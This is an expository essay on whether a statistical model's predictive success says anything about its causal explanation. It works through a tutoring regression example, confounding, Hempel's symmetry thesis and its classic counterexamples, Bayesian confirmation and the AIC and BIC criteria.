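# To Explain or to Predict: What Predictive Success and Failure Show About Explanatory Models

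## The question and the terms it uses

Scientists build statistical models to explain or to predict. An explanatory model represents what causes an outcome, and by how much. A predictive model forecasts outcomes in new cases, and can use any method, whether or not anyone can interpret it. In the social, cognitive and life sciences, both purposes often rely on the same methods, usually some form of regression, so it is easy to mistake success at one for success at the other. The statistician Shmueli (2010) observed in *To Explain or to Predict?* that economists, psychologists and education researchers use statistical models almost exclusively for causal explanation, and often assume that a model that explains well will predict well.

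The question became more pressing in the 2010s, when machine-learning methods began to forecast some kinds of human behaviour better than specialists' theories did, and many people therefore called for a reform of scientific method. According to *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), the debate continues, but the revolution that came was the adoption of methods for estimating causes and effects, not the validation of theories by their predictions. It therefore remains an open question what we can learn about a model's explanation from its forecasts.

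### A regression of exam results on tutoring

Take a school that records two things about each pupil: hours of private tutoring over the year, and the result in the final exam. A researcher fits a straight line to the records:

score = a + b × hours + error

This line is the model. The data-generating process is whatever produced the scores, including the tutoring, ability, sleep, that year's questions and the examiner's mood. The researcher chooses a and b so that the line passes as close as possible to the recorded points. Its fit to the sample is how close it gets, which researchers usually report as R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for.

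A model's fit to the sample used to estimate it tends to overstate how well it will predict new cases. Given ten pupils with different hours of tutoring, a curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through every point, for a perfect R² of 1, and still predict the eleventh pupil's result badly. This is overfitting, in which the curve follows chance features of one sample. The usual guard against it is to measure accuracy out-of-sample, on pupils whose results were not used to fit the model. In cross-validation, for instance, the researcher splits the pupils into five groups, fits the model to four of them, predicts the results of the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been predicted once. A model's predictive power is its accuracy on cases that were not used to fit it.

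Two sorts of error go into a bad forecast. Suppose the researcher could draw many samples of pupils from the same population and refit the model each time. For a pupil with ten hours of tutoring, the refitted models would give a range of predictions. Their bias is the gap between the average of those predictions and the true mean score at ten hours; their variance is how much the predictions differ from sample to sample. Shmueli uses the standard decomposition:

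expected squared error = Var(Y) + bias² + variance

Var(Y) is the scatter of individual scores around the true mean, which remains even when the model is right and its coefficients are exact. If tutoring stops helping after twenty hours, a straight line will be biased, while the ten-coefficient curve will have little bias but very high variance. A forecaster cares only about the sum of Var(Y), squared bias and the variance of the model's estimates.

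### Observing and setting

The researcher may want b for another reason, to learn how tutoring affects achievement. Hof (2014), in *Does Private Tutoring Work?*, studied 13,472 Swiss ninth-graders. About 30 per cent of that year group in Switzerland took private lessons. Regressions of achievement on tutoring generally give large negative estimates. If these estimates measured the effect of tutoring, parents would have reason not to pay for it. Hof's explanation is that pupils who are doing badly are the ones who go to tutors.

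Randomised trials, in which researchers decide by lot who gets the lessons, remove that difficulty. *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) pooled 89 of them and found that tutoring raised results by 0.288 standard deviations. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (2024) reviewed 265 trials and found that large American programmes had a positive effect, but only a third to a half as large as in its full sample. These trials covered different pupils and kinds of tutoring from Hof's, so the figures do not measure quite the same thing. Still, the change of sign is what one would expect if weaker pupils seek out tutors.

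A made-up school of 100 pupils shows how the same facts can produce both signs. Half the pupils started the year weak and half started strong. Each had either ten hours of tutoring or none, and ten hours raises any pupil's score by exactly 5 points.

| Pupils | Ten hours of tutoring | No tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Weak at the start | 40 pupils, mean score 55 | 10 pupils, mean score 50 |
| Strong at the start | 10 pupils, mean score 75 | 40 pupils, mean score 70 |
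| All | 50 pupils, mean score 59 | 50 pupils, mean score 66 |

The pupils who had tutoring scored 7 points lower on average than the others. The mean score would have been 65 if the school had given all 100 pupils ten hours of tutoring, and 60 if it had given them none. The causal effect is how much the outcome would change if someone set the cause to a different value. Here it is an increase of 5 points.

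Statisticians write the two quantities differently. P(Y | X=x) is the distribution of the outcome Y among cases where X happens to be x. P(Y | do(X=x)) is the distribution that would result if someone set X to x for everyone. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose paper *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines it as an operation on a model. The model describes the data-generating process as a list of equations, one for each variable. In the school example, one equation determines hours of tutoring from a pupil's starting level and some outside factors, and another determines the score from starting level, hours and luck. The operation do(hours = 10) replaces the equation for hours with the constant 10 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Starting level then no longer affects how much tutoring a pupil gets.

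In the example, the two expected scores differ only in their weights. Among pupils who had tutoring, 80 per cent were weak, so their expected score is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 75 = 59. When the school tutors everybody, only half the tutored pupils are weak, so the expected score is 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 75 = 65. Both figures are correct. If we know only that a new pupil at this school has a tutor, the best guess for that pupil's score is 59. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) illustrates the same difference by contrasting the chance of rain when a barometer reads low with the chance of rain after somebody has set the barometer low by hand.

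Starting level is a confounder here, a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. Adding it to the regression in effect compares weak pupils with weak pupils and strong with strong, which recovers the 5 points and also makes the forecasts more accurate. Real data usually involve many confounders, and they do not all bias the estimate in the same direction. Hof found that richer and better-educated parents send their children to tutors more often, which by itself would make tutoring look better than it is. Hof calculated that, without any assumption about who seeks tutoring, the Swiss records are compatible with an average effect on reading anywhere between a loss of 382 points and a gain of 265, on a test where 95 per cent of pupils scored between 347 and 675.

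Adding every variable in the file to a regression can remove part of the effect a researcher wants to measure. A mediator is a variable through which the cause acts on the outcome. If tutoring works partly by getting pupils to study more on their own, the time they spend doing so is a mediator, and a regression that holds it fixed will leave out that part of the effect. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) therefore advise against disturbing any path through which the cause affects the outcome.

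A collider is a common effect of two variables. *Private Tutoring and Academic Achievement in a Selective Education System* (2022) points out that selective schools usually admit pupils on measured performance, and that applicants may pay for help to reach the threshold. Ability and tutoring both help a pupil get in, so admission is a collider. A pupil who got in without a tutor is probably able, whereas a tutored pupil may have needed the help. Among admitted pupils, tutoring will therefore tend to go with lower ability and lower later marks, even if tutoring and ability were unrelated among applicants and the lessons harmed nobody. A researcher creates this association by studying only admitted pupils or by adding admission to the regression.

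Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation*, call a model causally biased if its choice of variables makes its estimate of a causal effect wrong however much data there is. Such a model can still give unbiased forecasts. In the school of 100, the regression on hours alone predicts 59 and 66, which are exactly the right means for new pupils of each kind, but its estimate of the effect of tutoring is wrong by 12 points.

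### Four inferences

Here, a model explains well if it gets the causes of the outcome, and the size of their effects, about right. Shmueli's term "explanatory power" means something weaker, the strength of the relationship that a causal model shows in the data it was fitted to. A model can have plenty of explanatory power even if its causal claim is false. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, find the word "explanation" misleading for causal effects, since a trial can establish that a treatment works while nobody knows how. They prefer "counterfactual prediction", the prediction of what would have happened had the world been different. That is a fair name, but here "prediction" alone means forecasting new cases as they come, with nobody intervening. If it also covered predicting the results of interventions, good explanations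 would predict well almost by definition.

People draw four inferences between explaining and predicting:

| | From | To | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model explains well | It predicts well | A model that explains well and predicts poorly |
| B | The model predicts poorly | It explains poorly | A model that explains well and predicts poorly |
| C | The model predicts well | It explains well | A model that predicts well and explains poorly |
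| D | The model explains poorly | It predicts poorly | A model that predicts well and explains poorly |

B is the contrapositive of A, which means it swaps the two halves of the conditional and negates both. D is the contrapositive of C. A conditional and its contrapositive are true in exactly the same circumstances, so a counterexample to one inference also refutes its contrapositive, but it does not refute the other two inferences.

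Tutoring is a case against A and B. Suppose a trial tutors half its pupils and correctly finds an effect of 0.288 standard deviations. A model containing only that effect is right about tutoring, but it will forecast an individual pupil's result hardly better than the class average would, because the effect accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. The barometer is a case against C and D, since it forecasts rain without causing it. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) makes both points in general terms: data may give insight into a mechanism without giving predictive power, and may allow accurate prediction even where they cannot settle the causal model.

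B and C matter most in practice because they go from something researchers can measure to something they cannot. Anyone with fresh data can check a forecast, but Hernán and colleagues stress that no algorithm can work out from observational data alone how accurate a causal estimate is. A and D go in the opposite direction, and people rely on A whenever they trust a well-supported theory to produce forecasts.

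Often the claim is a comparative one, that the better of two explanatory models is also the better predictor. In this form the four claims become equivalent, provided there are no ties. Comparative A is the claim that if a model M explains better than a model N, M also predicts better. Suppose A is true and M predicts better than N. If N explained better, A would imply that N predicts better, which is false. So M explains better, and this establishes comparative C. B and D follow by swapping M and N. A single pair in which the worse explanation predicts better therefore refutes all four, and Shmueli constructs one from a regression with two variables. The equivalence fails when ties are allowed. If two models predict equally well but one explains better, A and D are false for that pair, while B and C do not apply to it.

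One counterexample refutes a strict rule but not a tendency, and most authors in this debate need only a tendency. Suppose that 10 of 100 models explain well. Nine of those 10 predict well, and so do 30 of the 90 that explain poorly. All four inferences in the table have exceptions here. Yet 60 of the 61 models that predict poorly also explain poorly, so poor prediction is strong evidence of poor explanation. Good prediction is much weaker evidence of good explanation, because only 9 of the 39 good predictors explain well, or 23 per cent, against 10 per cent for a model picked at random. In any such collection the four tendencies point in the same direction, because association is symmetrical, but they can differ a great deal in strength.

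How strong they are in real research is an empirical question, and the answer depends on which models are compared. Scholz and Bürkner fitted 1,728,000 models to 28,800 simulated data sets in which they had set the true effect. They compared only models that used the same variables but differed in other assumptions, such as the shape of the outcome's distribution. When the choice of variables introduced no causal bias, models with better out-of-sample prediction generally had a smaller error in the estimated effect. Depending on the scenario, this held in 95 to 99 per cent of data sets for outcomes with only a lower limit, and in 63 to 94 per cent for outcomes with both a lower and an upper limit. When the models all left out a confounder or all included a collider, the pattern was inconsistent.

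Shmueli denies A, which in her terms is the claim that predictive power follows from explanatory power. Hernán and colleagues deny C wherever the question is causal. The statistician Leo Breiman, in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), and the psychologists Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall, in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017), rely on B and want scientists to give predictive accuracy much more weight. They need B to hold only as a tendency, so they can be right even if Shmueli is right about the strict rule.

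## Whether explanation and prediction have the same logical structure

Philosophers of science once widely held that explanations and predictions are the same kind of argument and differ only in whether the event is already known to have happened. If so, something close to inferences A and C would hold for every adequate explanation and prediction. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) is the classic statement of this view. Nicholas Rescher, then an undergraduate student of Hempel's, recalls in the memoir *H2O* that the paper set the agenda for a generation.

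### Explanation as deduction from laws

One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is a mercury thermometer that somebody plunges into hot water. The mercury dips for a moment before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room; once the mercury warms up, it expands much more than the glass did. Written out in full, this explanation contains two kinds of statement. Some describe particular conditions, such as that the tube is glass, that mercury partly fills it and that it went into hot water. The others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. From all of them together it follows logically that the mercury will dip and then rise:

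particular conditions C1, …, Ck + general laws L1, …, Lr → event E

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, after *nomos*, the Greek word for law. Shmueli calls it hypothetico-deductive, a term more often used for testing a hypothesis by deducing its consequences. Hempel and Oppenheim require that the premises logically entail E, include at least one general law that the deduction needs, be testable by experiment or observation, and be true.

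None of the four conditions depends on when someone puts the argument together. A physicist who sees the mercury dip and then finds the laws and conditions has explained the dip, and one who knows them beforehand can use the same argument to predict it. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless the same argument, made in time, could have predicted the event. They knew that everyday explanations often fail this test, and they considered such explanations incomplete. For example, people say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed, yet nobody could have predicted the accident from the blow-out alone.

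The symmetry thesis is the claim that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), divided it into two claims. The first is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, which is close to inference A. The second is that every adequate prediction could have served as an explanation, which is close to inference C. Neither match is exact, because Hempel was judging single arguments rather than a model's accuracy over many cases.

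In an early objection, the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that a prediction can turn out false, whereas the 1948 requirements ruled out false explanations by definition. Hempel (1962) agreed in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* that the requirement of truth was too strict. Rescher argued that the thesis takes for granted what sort of laws the universe has, since laws might fix the future without fixing the past. Hempel replied with an imaginary world that consists of a screen showing one colour a second. Green always follows blue, yellow always follows green or red, and red always follows yellow. If the third colour is yellow, the laws fix every later colour, but the first two could have been blue and green or yellow and red. To explain the yellow, one would find out that the first colour was, say, blue, and deduce green and then yellow. The same deduction could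 have predicted the yellow. In Hempel's view, Rescher had confused explaining an event with inferring what came before it.

### Predictions that do not explain

The barometer fits the deductive-nomological pattern. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, supposes for the sake of argument that a storm follows every sharp fall in the reading. The law and the reading then entail the storm, but the reading does not explain it, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Sailors before Newton could likewise work out high and low water from the position and phase of the moon, but they did not know what connected the moon to the tides. Another of Salmon's examples is a man who faithfully takes his wife's birth-control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so one can correctly deduce that he will not, but the pills are not the reason.

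The flagpole case, which Hempel owed to his colleague Sylvain Bromberger, is harder to explain away because the law involved is exact. Light travels in straight lines, so on level ground

shadow = height / tan(elevation of the sun)

When the sun stands at 45 degrees, an 80-foot pole casts an 80-foot shadow. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can deduce the third. The height of the pole explains the length of the shadow, but hardly anyone would accept that the shadow explains why the pole is 80 feet high, even though both deductions use the same law and have the same form. An explanation of the height would mention the people who put the pole up and what they wanted it for.

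Salmon's diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. Hempel had considered and rejected a similar argument about a version of the example with an observer's viewing angle in place of the shadow. The argument is that we can change the angle by changing the pole's height, but can't change the height by changing the angle. Hempel replied that if the observer stays put, anyone who changes the angle must have changed the height.

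That reply works only because it holds everything except the pole fixed. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that an explanation identifies factors that one could change to change the outcome. To test whether the shadow is such a factor for the pole's height, someone has to change the shadow by some means other than changing the pole. Waiting an hour for the sun to move changes the shadow, and the pole is still 80 feet high. Pearl's operation do(shadow = x) expresses the same idea, since it replaces the equation for the shadow and leaves the pole's equation unchanged.

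In 1965 Hempel considered the example of Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict the fever, but nobody would say that the patient has a fever because of the spots. Hempel did not think this was decisive. He suggested that a local injection of a little measles virus might produce the spots without the rest of the illness. Then it would not be a law that the fever always follows the spots, and the argument from spots to fever would not be a proper deductive-nomological one. But Hempel allowed that the spots would remain a usually reliable basis for prediction, so there would still be good forecasts that explain nothing. He also checked for a law by imagining the spots being produced artificially, which tests whether they cause the fever.

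Many forecasts use no law. A statistician can predict fairly well from past records how many marriages or road deaths the United States will have next month. In 1962 Hempel agreed with Scheffler and the philosopher Michael Scriven, another critic, that such predictions do not explain what they predict. By 1965 he was less sure, because on some theories of probability such a forecast is sound only if the cases are random draws from a population with stable statistical characteristics. That assumption is a statistical law, so the forecast might count as an incomplete explanation. Hempel therefore left open whether every adequate prediction could explain what it predicts. Even if he was right about the hidden law, the stability of the monthly number of road deaths explains very little about why people die on the roads.

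### Explanations that could not have predicted

Hempel continued to hold that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. For deductive-nomological explanations this claim is almost trivial, because anyone who had known the premises in time could have deduced the event. He also defended the claim for statistical explanations, whose premises only make the event probable. In general, he required an acceptable explanation of an event to show that the event was to be expected, at least with reasonable probability.

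Scriven's best-known counterexample is paresis, a form of late syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis get it, but Salmon estimates that only about 25 per cent of them do. We should therefore predict that any one untreated patient will not develop paresis. Scriven argued that if the patient does develop it, the syphilis explains it. Hempel replied that a necessary condition does not in general explain an event. Only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but having bought a ticket does not explain why someone won.

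Scriven and Hempel seem to be answering different questions. About 25 of every 100 people with untreated syphilis will develop paresis, while no one who never had syphilis will. The infection explains that difference, but it cannot explain why those 25 developed paresis and the other 75 did not, since all 100 were infected.

Salmon thought the paresis case counted against Hempel's condition for statistical explanations, but not against his condition for deductive ones. His own account of statistical explanation dropped the requirement of high probability and required instead that the probabilities be correct, whether high or low. By that standard, a doctor who knows that untreated syphilis raises the risk of paresis from zero to 25 per cent can explain a case of paresis even if she could not have predicted it.

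Hempel thought that a more complete explanation would restore the link with prediction. Strong ultraviolet radiation very often does not lead to skin cancer, so exposure alone does not allow a prediction. But if some people are sensitive to radiation and always develop cancer after strong exposure, then exposure and sensitivity together entail the cancer. However, the cancer may be the only evidence of the sensitivity. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing. Scriven had described similar cases. Investigators infer partly from a bridge's collapse that metal fatigue was severe enough to cause it, and people learn that a husband's jealousy was strong enough to drive him to murder only once he has killed his wife.

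Hempel answered that the thesis is conditional. Someone who had known all the premises beforehand could have predicted the event, and a test for radiation sensitivity might one day supply the missing premise. This defence is sound, but it makes the thesis much less useful for judging explanations by their forecasts. The thesis supports Inference B, from poor prediction to poor explanation, only where the forecaster knew every relevant condition in advance. For example, an engineer who understands metal fatigue perfectly but cannot see inside the beams will still forecast bridge collapses poorly.

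Scriven also argued that evolutionary biology explains what has evolved without predicting what will evolve. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin made a similar argument, and Hempel answered it by separating the story of evolution from the theory. The story describes when dinosaurs appeared and died out, but explains neither event. The theory of mutation and natural selection might help explain the extinction, but only with many further hypotheses about the dinosaurs' surroundings and competitors. Hempel argued that if those hypotheses were specific enough to make the extinction probable, they would also have been a basis for predicting it.

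In all these replies Hempel sets a high standard for explanation. The philosopher Philip Kitcher describes the general objection that Scriven pressed, which is that people often accept a statement as explanatory although they cannot turn it into a derivation of the event. Much research in the social and life sciences produces such statements. A correct estimate of the average effect of tutoring does not entail any particular pupil's mark or make it probable, so by Hempel's standard it does not explain the mark. Hempel's thesis is therefore compatible with the tutoring counterexample to inference A, which requires only that a model get a cause and the size of its effect right.

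### Prediction and understanding as separate goals

Heather Douglas writes in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009) that most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s. People who worked on forecasting had their own reasons to distinguish explanation from prediction. Shmueli cites Olaf Helmer and Rescher's *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (1959) for the point that the uncertainty in an explanation differs in nature from the uncertainty in a prediction.

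Hempel's own description of explanation and prediction suggests one way they could differ. Someone explaining an event takes the event as given and looks for premises, so they are unsure of the causes, whereas someone predicting takes the premises as given and is unsure what will happen. Hempel noted that even astronomers need premises about the future, such as that no unexpected comet will hit Mars before the date in question. They can usually take that for granted, but a person forecasting an election or a price has many more possible disturbances to worry about. A person explaining the result afterwards can look up which of them occurred. Shmueli connects this difference with the need for methods designed for forecasting, such as the Delphi method, which collects the judgements of a panel of experts over several rounds.

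Robert Dubin's *Theory Building* (1969), in a passage that Shmueli quotes, treats prediction and understanding as separate but compatible goals of theories about human behaviour. A theory may achieve both, but a researcher who has shown that it achieves one still has to check the other.

Many philosophers lost interest in prediction. Douglas notes that by 1963 Rescher thought it more appropriate to see science as rooted in explanation than in prediction. When Hempel reprinted his 1948 paper with Oppenheim in 1965, he left out a paragraph that had traced the importance of explanation to its "potential predictive force".

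### Explanations as a route to new predictions

Douglas wants to recover the idea in that lost paragraph without reviving the symmetry thesis. She argues that science needs explanations because the world is too complicated for people to take in fact by fact. Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows every fact and can predict everything, might not need them. Explanations organise the world well enough for scientists to work out what a theory implies in a new situation. Those implications are predictions, and scientists test them to correct the explanation. For example, if low pressure, and not the barometer, causes rain, forecasters can predict rain where the pressure is low. When they find that low pressure is not enough, they can add temperature and moisture to the explanation and make better forecasts.

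For Hempel, an adequate explanation could have predicted the very event it explains, whereas Douglas asks only that it lead to some further prediction that scientists can test. On Douglas's view, evolutionary theory did not have to predict the dinosaurs to explain them. Biologists use it to predict which kinds of fossil they will find in rocks of a given age, that no human fossils will turn up with those of Tyrannosaurus, and how similar the genes of various species will be. The predictions about fossils count even though the animals died long ago, because for Douglas a prediction concerns what the predictor does not yet know. But Kipling's story of how the elephant got its trunk names a cause and yields no successful prediction. Such a story may still give people a sense of understanding, though Douglas, citing J. D. Trout, reports that this sense can come from overconfidence and hindsight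 alone.

Douglas's criterion does not separate causes from correlations. Barometer readings, for example, yield many testable predictions about the weather, many of them correct, without causing the weather. Douglas leaves the forms of explanation to existing accounts based on laws, causes, mechanisms or unification. She adds that a scientific explanation of any form must help scientists devise new tests.

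She also holds that scientists must give up an explanation once its predictions have widely and clearly failed, however much it seems to explain. This resembles inference B, but how much a failed prediction counts against an explanation depends on what the explanation implies. If an account of tutoring is correct, another trial with similar pupils and lessons would find a similar average gain, and a clear failure to find one would count heavily against the account. The account does not imply that anyone can forecast a particular pupil's mark from hours of tutoring, so bad forecasts of individual marks are weak evidence against it.

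Scholz and Bürkner restate Douglas's conclusion in statistical terms for their simulations. Researchers who simulate societies on computers have had a similar dispute. Joshua Epstein argued in 2008 that predictive capacity should play only a minor part in judging an explanation, and *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) objects that this goes against centuries of scientific practice. Douglas and Magnus report in *State of the field* that there is also disagreement about how much a successful new prediction supports a theory.

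The counterexamples show that explaining and predicting are different achievements. A sailor can predict the tide without knowing its cause, and a doctor can know the cause of a patient's paresis without having been able to predict it. But such cases cannot show how often the two go together. Koplik spots show that an accurate predictor need not be a cause, but not whether one in ten accurate predictors is a cause, or nine in ten.

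## What a correct prediction is evidence for

A correct prediction supports a theory to the extent that the result was more probable if the theory is true than if its rivals are. Bayes' theorem expresses this in terms of odds:

odds on the theory after the result = odds before × P(result | theory) / P(result | rivals)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Its denominator is an average over the rivals, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. If the ratio is 1, the result does not change the odds, however accurate the prediction was.

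### One prediction, two sets of rivals

In the made-up school of 100 pupils, tutored pupils scored 7 points lower than the others, even though ten hours of tutoring raises any pupil's score by 5. Suppose a researcher who doesn't know the pupils' starting levels proposes that tutoring does harm, lowering scores by 7 points. This harm theory predicts that next year's tutored pupils will again score between 5 and 9 points lower than the rest, and they do. Allowing for luck, the theory gave that result a probability of 0.8. Before seeing this result, the researcher thought the theory 20 per cent likely.

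At first the researcher considers only one rival to the harm theory, which is that tutoring and scores are unrelated and this year's gap was a coincidence. If that were true, the probability of a second gap of the same size would be only 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.02 = 40, so odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 1, and the harm theory is now 91 per cent likely.

A colleague then points out that weak pupils may be the ones who go to tutors, and that the lessons may help them. This selection theory also gives the result a probability of 0.8. Suppose the researcher had started with 20 per cent on harm, 20 per cent on coincidence and 60 per cent on selection. The rivals' average probability for the result is then 0.605, the likelihood ratio is 1.3, and the probability of the harm theory rises from 20 to 25 per cent. More years of correct forecasts would rule out coincidence but would never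 raise the harm theory above 25 per cent, because the selection theory makes the same forecasts.

The two theories do make different predictions about a trial in which the school assigns tutoring at random. The harm theory predicts that the tutored pupils would score 7 points lower, and the selection theory predicts that they would score 5 points higher. So how far one can infer a good explanation from good predictions (inference C) depends on whether the serious rivals predict something different.

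### Risky and safe predictions

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that someone who did not know the theory would have expected to fail. The psychologist Paul Meehl complained that predictions in psychology usually carry very little risk. Meehl (1967) described the practice in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*. A psychologist derives from a theory only that one group will score higher than another, tests the null hypothesis that there is no difference, rejects it if the data would be very improbable under it, and takes the rejection as support for the theory.

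Meehl objected that the null hypothesis is practically always false, because almost everything about people is at least slightly related to everything else. He and David Lykken analysed records of more than 55,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota, with 45 variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. They found statistically significant relationships in 91 per cent of the pairs of variables.

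Meehl imagines drawing theories from one urn and experiments from another and pairing them at random, so that no theory has anything to do with its experiment. With enough data, every experiment will show some difference, and about half the time it will be in the direction the theory predicted, so a worthless theory passes about half its tests. Passing can therefore at most double the odds that a theory is true, even if a true theory would be certain to get the direction right, since 1 / 0.5 = 2. Meehl compares passing such a test to a meteorological theory correctly predicting rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

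When a theory predicts only the direction of a difference, more precise experiments make it easier for a worthless theory to pass. In a small study, such a theory will often fail because the study can't detect small differences, but its chance of passing rises towards one half as precision improves. In physics, a theory commonly predicts a particular number, so more precise measurement leaves less room for a false theory to pass. General relativity, for example, predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers checked during the eclipse of 1919. Meehl (1990) later distinguished strong theories, which predict a number, from weak ones, which predict only a direction or an association.

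Meehl did not think psychologists could start predicting numbers right away, and he warned against quantifying theories too early. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, agrees with Meehl's diagnosis but also doubts that physics-like models are the answer, since even the best-known models of social behaviour are gross oversimplifications. He advises researchers to stop testing against nulls that nobody believes, build the best model available and collect data until they can do better. A commenter on the post objects that Meehl was too hard on directional predictions, which can be a real test if the opposite direction was plausible. The tutoring trial is such a case because the harm theory and the selection theory predict opposite signs, so the sign of the result would be enough to distinguish them.

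### Data the theory was built to fit

The likelihood ratio does not depend on when a theory was proposed. A theory that gives a result a probability of 0.8 does so whether the theorist proposed it before or after seeing the result. Yet many scientists give more credit for predicting data than for accommodating them, which means building a theory to fit data already known. According to Douglas and Magnus, people would regard a scientist who falsely claimed to have predicted her results as dishonest, and the philosopher Michael Gardner compared such a lie to fabricating results.

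Predictivism is the view that predicting data supports a theory more than accommodating data already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute back to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and that those grounds, rather than the timing, provide the extra support.

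Data can support a theory that someone used them to build, though some philosophers have claimed they never can. Colin Howson gives the example of an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws a large number of tickets, putting each one back, finds that 60 per cent are black, and proposes that about 60 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black. The hypothesis comes entirely from the data, and the data support it very well. But in a case the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1959, researchers compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. They made so many comparisons that some high correlations were likely to turn up by chance, and a hypothesis chosen afterwards to fit one of them would have little support.

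In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest that accommodation is defective only when the method of accommodating the data fails to guard against overfitting. They compare two imaginary scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor proposes a theory from the first part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before proposing a theory that fits them. Hitchcock and Sober ask whose theory we should expect to do better on future data.

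Annie fitted her theory to all the data, while Penny fitted hers to the first part and predicted the rest. Since real data contain errors, Annie could have overfitted any part of them. If Penny had overfitted the first part, her theory would probably have predicted the rest badly, so her success is evidence that she didn't. We have no similar evidence about Annie. Someone who knows only that Penny predicted and Annie accommodated therefore has a reason to prefer Penny's theory.

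That reason disappears once we know more about the theories. If the two scientists proposed the same theory, its future accuracy can't depend on who proposed it. If the theories differ but we can calculate how well each balances fit against complexity, we don't need Penny's success as a clue to that balance. Annie may even have an advantage. If both scientists fit a straight line, she uses more data, so her estimates of its slope and height will usually be more accurate.

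Patrick Maher's coin-tossing example has the same structure. One person correctly calls 99 tosses in advance, and another recites the 99 results after seeing them. Both then say that the next toss will be heads. We trust the first person much more, because someone without a reliable method would be very unlikely to get 99 calls right. Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses alternate between heads and tails. Now both people predict tails for toss 100, and we trust them about equally, since anyone can see the pattern.

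Hitchcock and Sober do not say how often real science resembles each of their cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that historians disagree, for example, about whether chemists accepted Mendeleev's periodic table because it predicted undiscovered elements. Finnur Dellsén has argued that accommodation can even be preferable, because scientists are less likely to have manipulated data they did not predict. In statistical work, researchers in Annie's position can often use cross-validation to get the benefit of prediction, as Penny does, from data they already have.

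### What Akaike's criterion estimates

The calculation that makes Penny's success redundant comes from an argument that Elliott Sober and Malcolm Forster published in 1994. They relied on a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike had proved in 1973. Take a model M with some numbers left open, such as score = a + b × hours + error. Fitting it means finding the version that makes the data most probable, which Forster and Sober call L(M). Akaike showed how to estimate how well a model fitted in this way will predict new data from the same process:

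estimated predictive accuracy of M = log P(data | L(M)) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term, the fit to the sample, overstates how well the model will predict a new sample. In large samples, and for a model that is close to right, each parameter improves the fit by about half a unit just by matching chance variation, and worsens predictions of a new sample by about half a unit. Subtracting one unit per parameter corrects for both. The result is the Akaike information criterion (AIC). Software usually multiplies it by −2, so that lower scores are better.

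Suppose a straight line fitted to data on 100 pupils has a log-likelihood of −350 and three adjustable parameters: a, b and the amount of scatter. A curve with ten coefficients has eleven parameters and fits better, at −345. Subtracting the number of parameters from each log-likelihood gives −353 for the line and −356 for the curve, so we should expect the line to predict better. Forster and Sober used this to explain why simplicity matters in choosing theories. An extra parameter is worth adding only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than one, so scientists can prefer simpler theories without assuming that nature is simple.

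A false model can get the best AIC score. Suppose tutoring helps a little less after twenty hours, so the true relationship between hours and pupils' scores has a slight bend. The straight line still gets the better AIC if adding the bend improves the log-likelihood by less than one unit. The line is often the right choice for forecasting even though it is false, because 100 pupils may be too few to estimate a slight bend well. AIC also can't distinguish between causal theories that imply the same line, so if the harm theory and the selection theory both imply this one, it gets −353 under either. Del Giudice (2024) calls the use of models optimised for prediction as explanations, without considering the trade-offs, the "Prediction-Explanation Fallacy", and notes that such models are often deliberately biased to prevent overfitting.

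The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, replaces the penalty k with (k/2) × log n, where n is the number of cases. With 100 pupils, the penalty is 2.3 per parameter, so a bend that raises the log-likelihood by 1.5 improves the AIC score but worsens the BIC score. BIC approximates the probability a model gave the data before its parameters were fitted, which a Bayesian needs to compare the probabilities of whole models. If one of the candidates is true, BIC will almost certainly select it in a large enough sample, whereas AIC will still select a model with one useless extra parameter about 16 per cent of the time.

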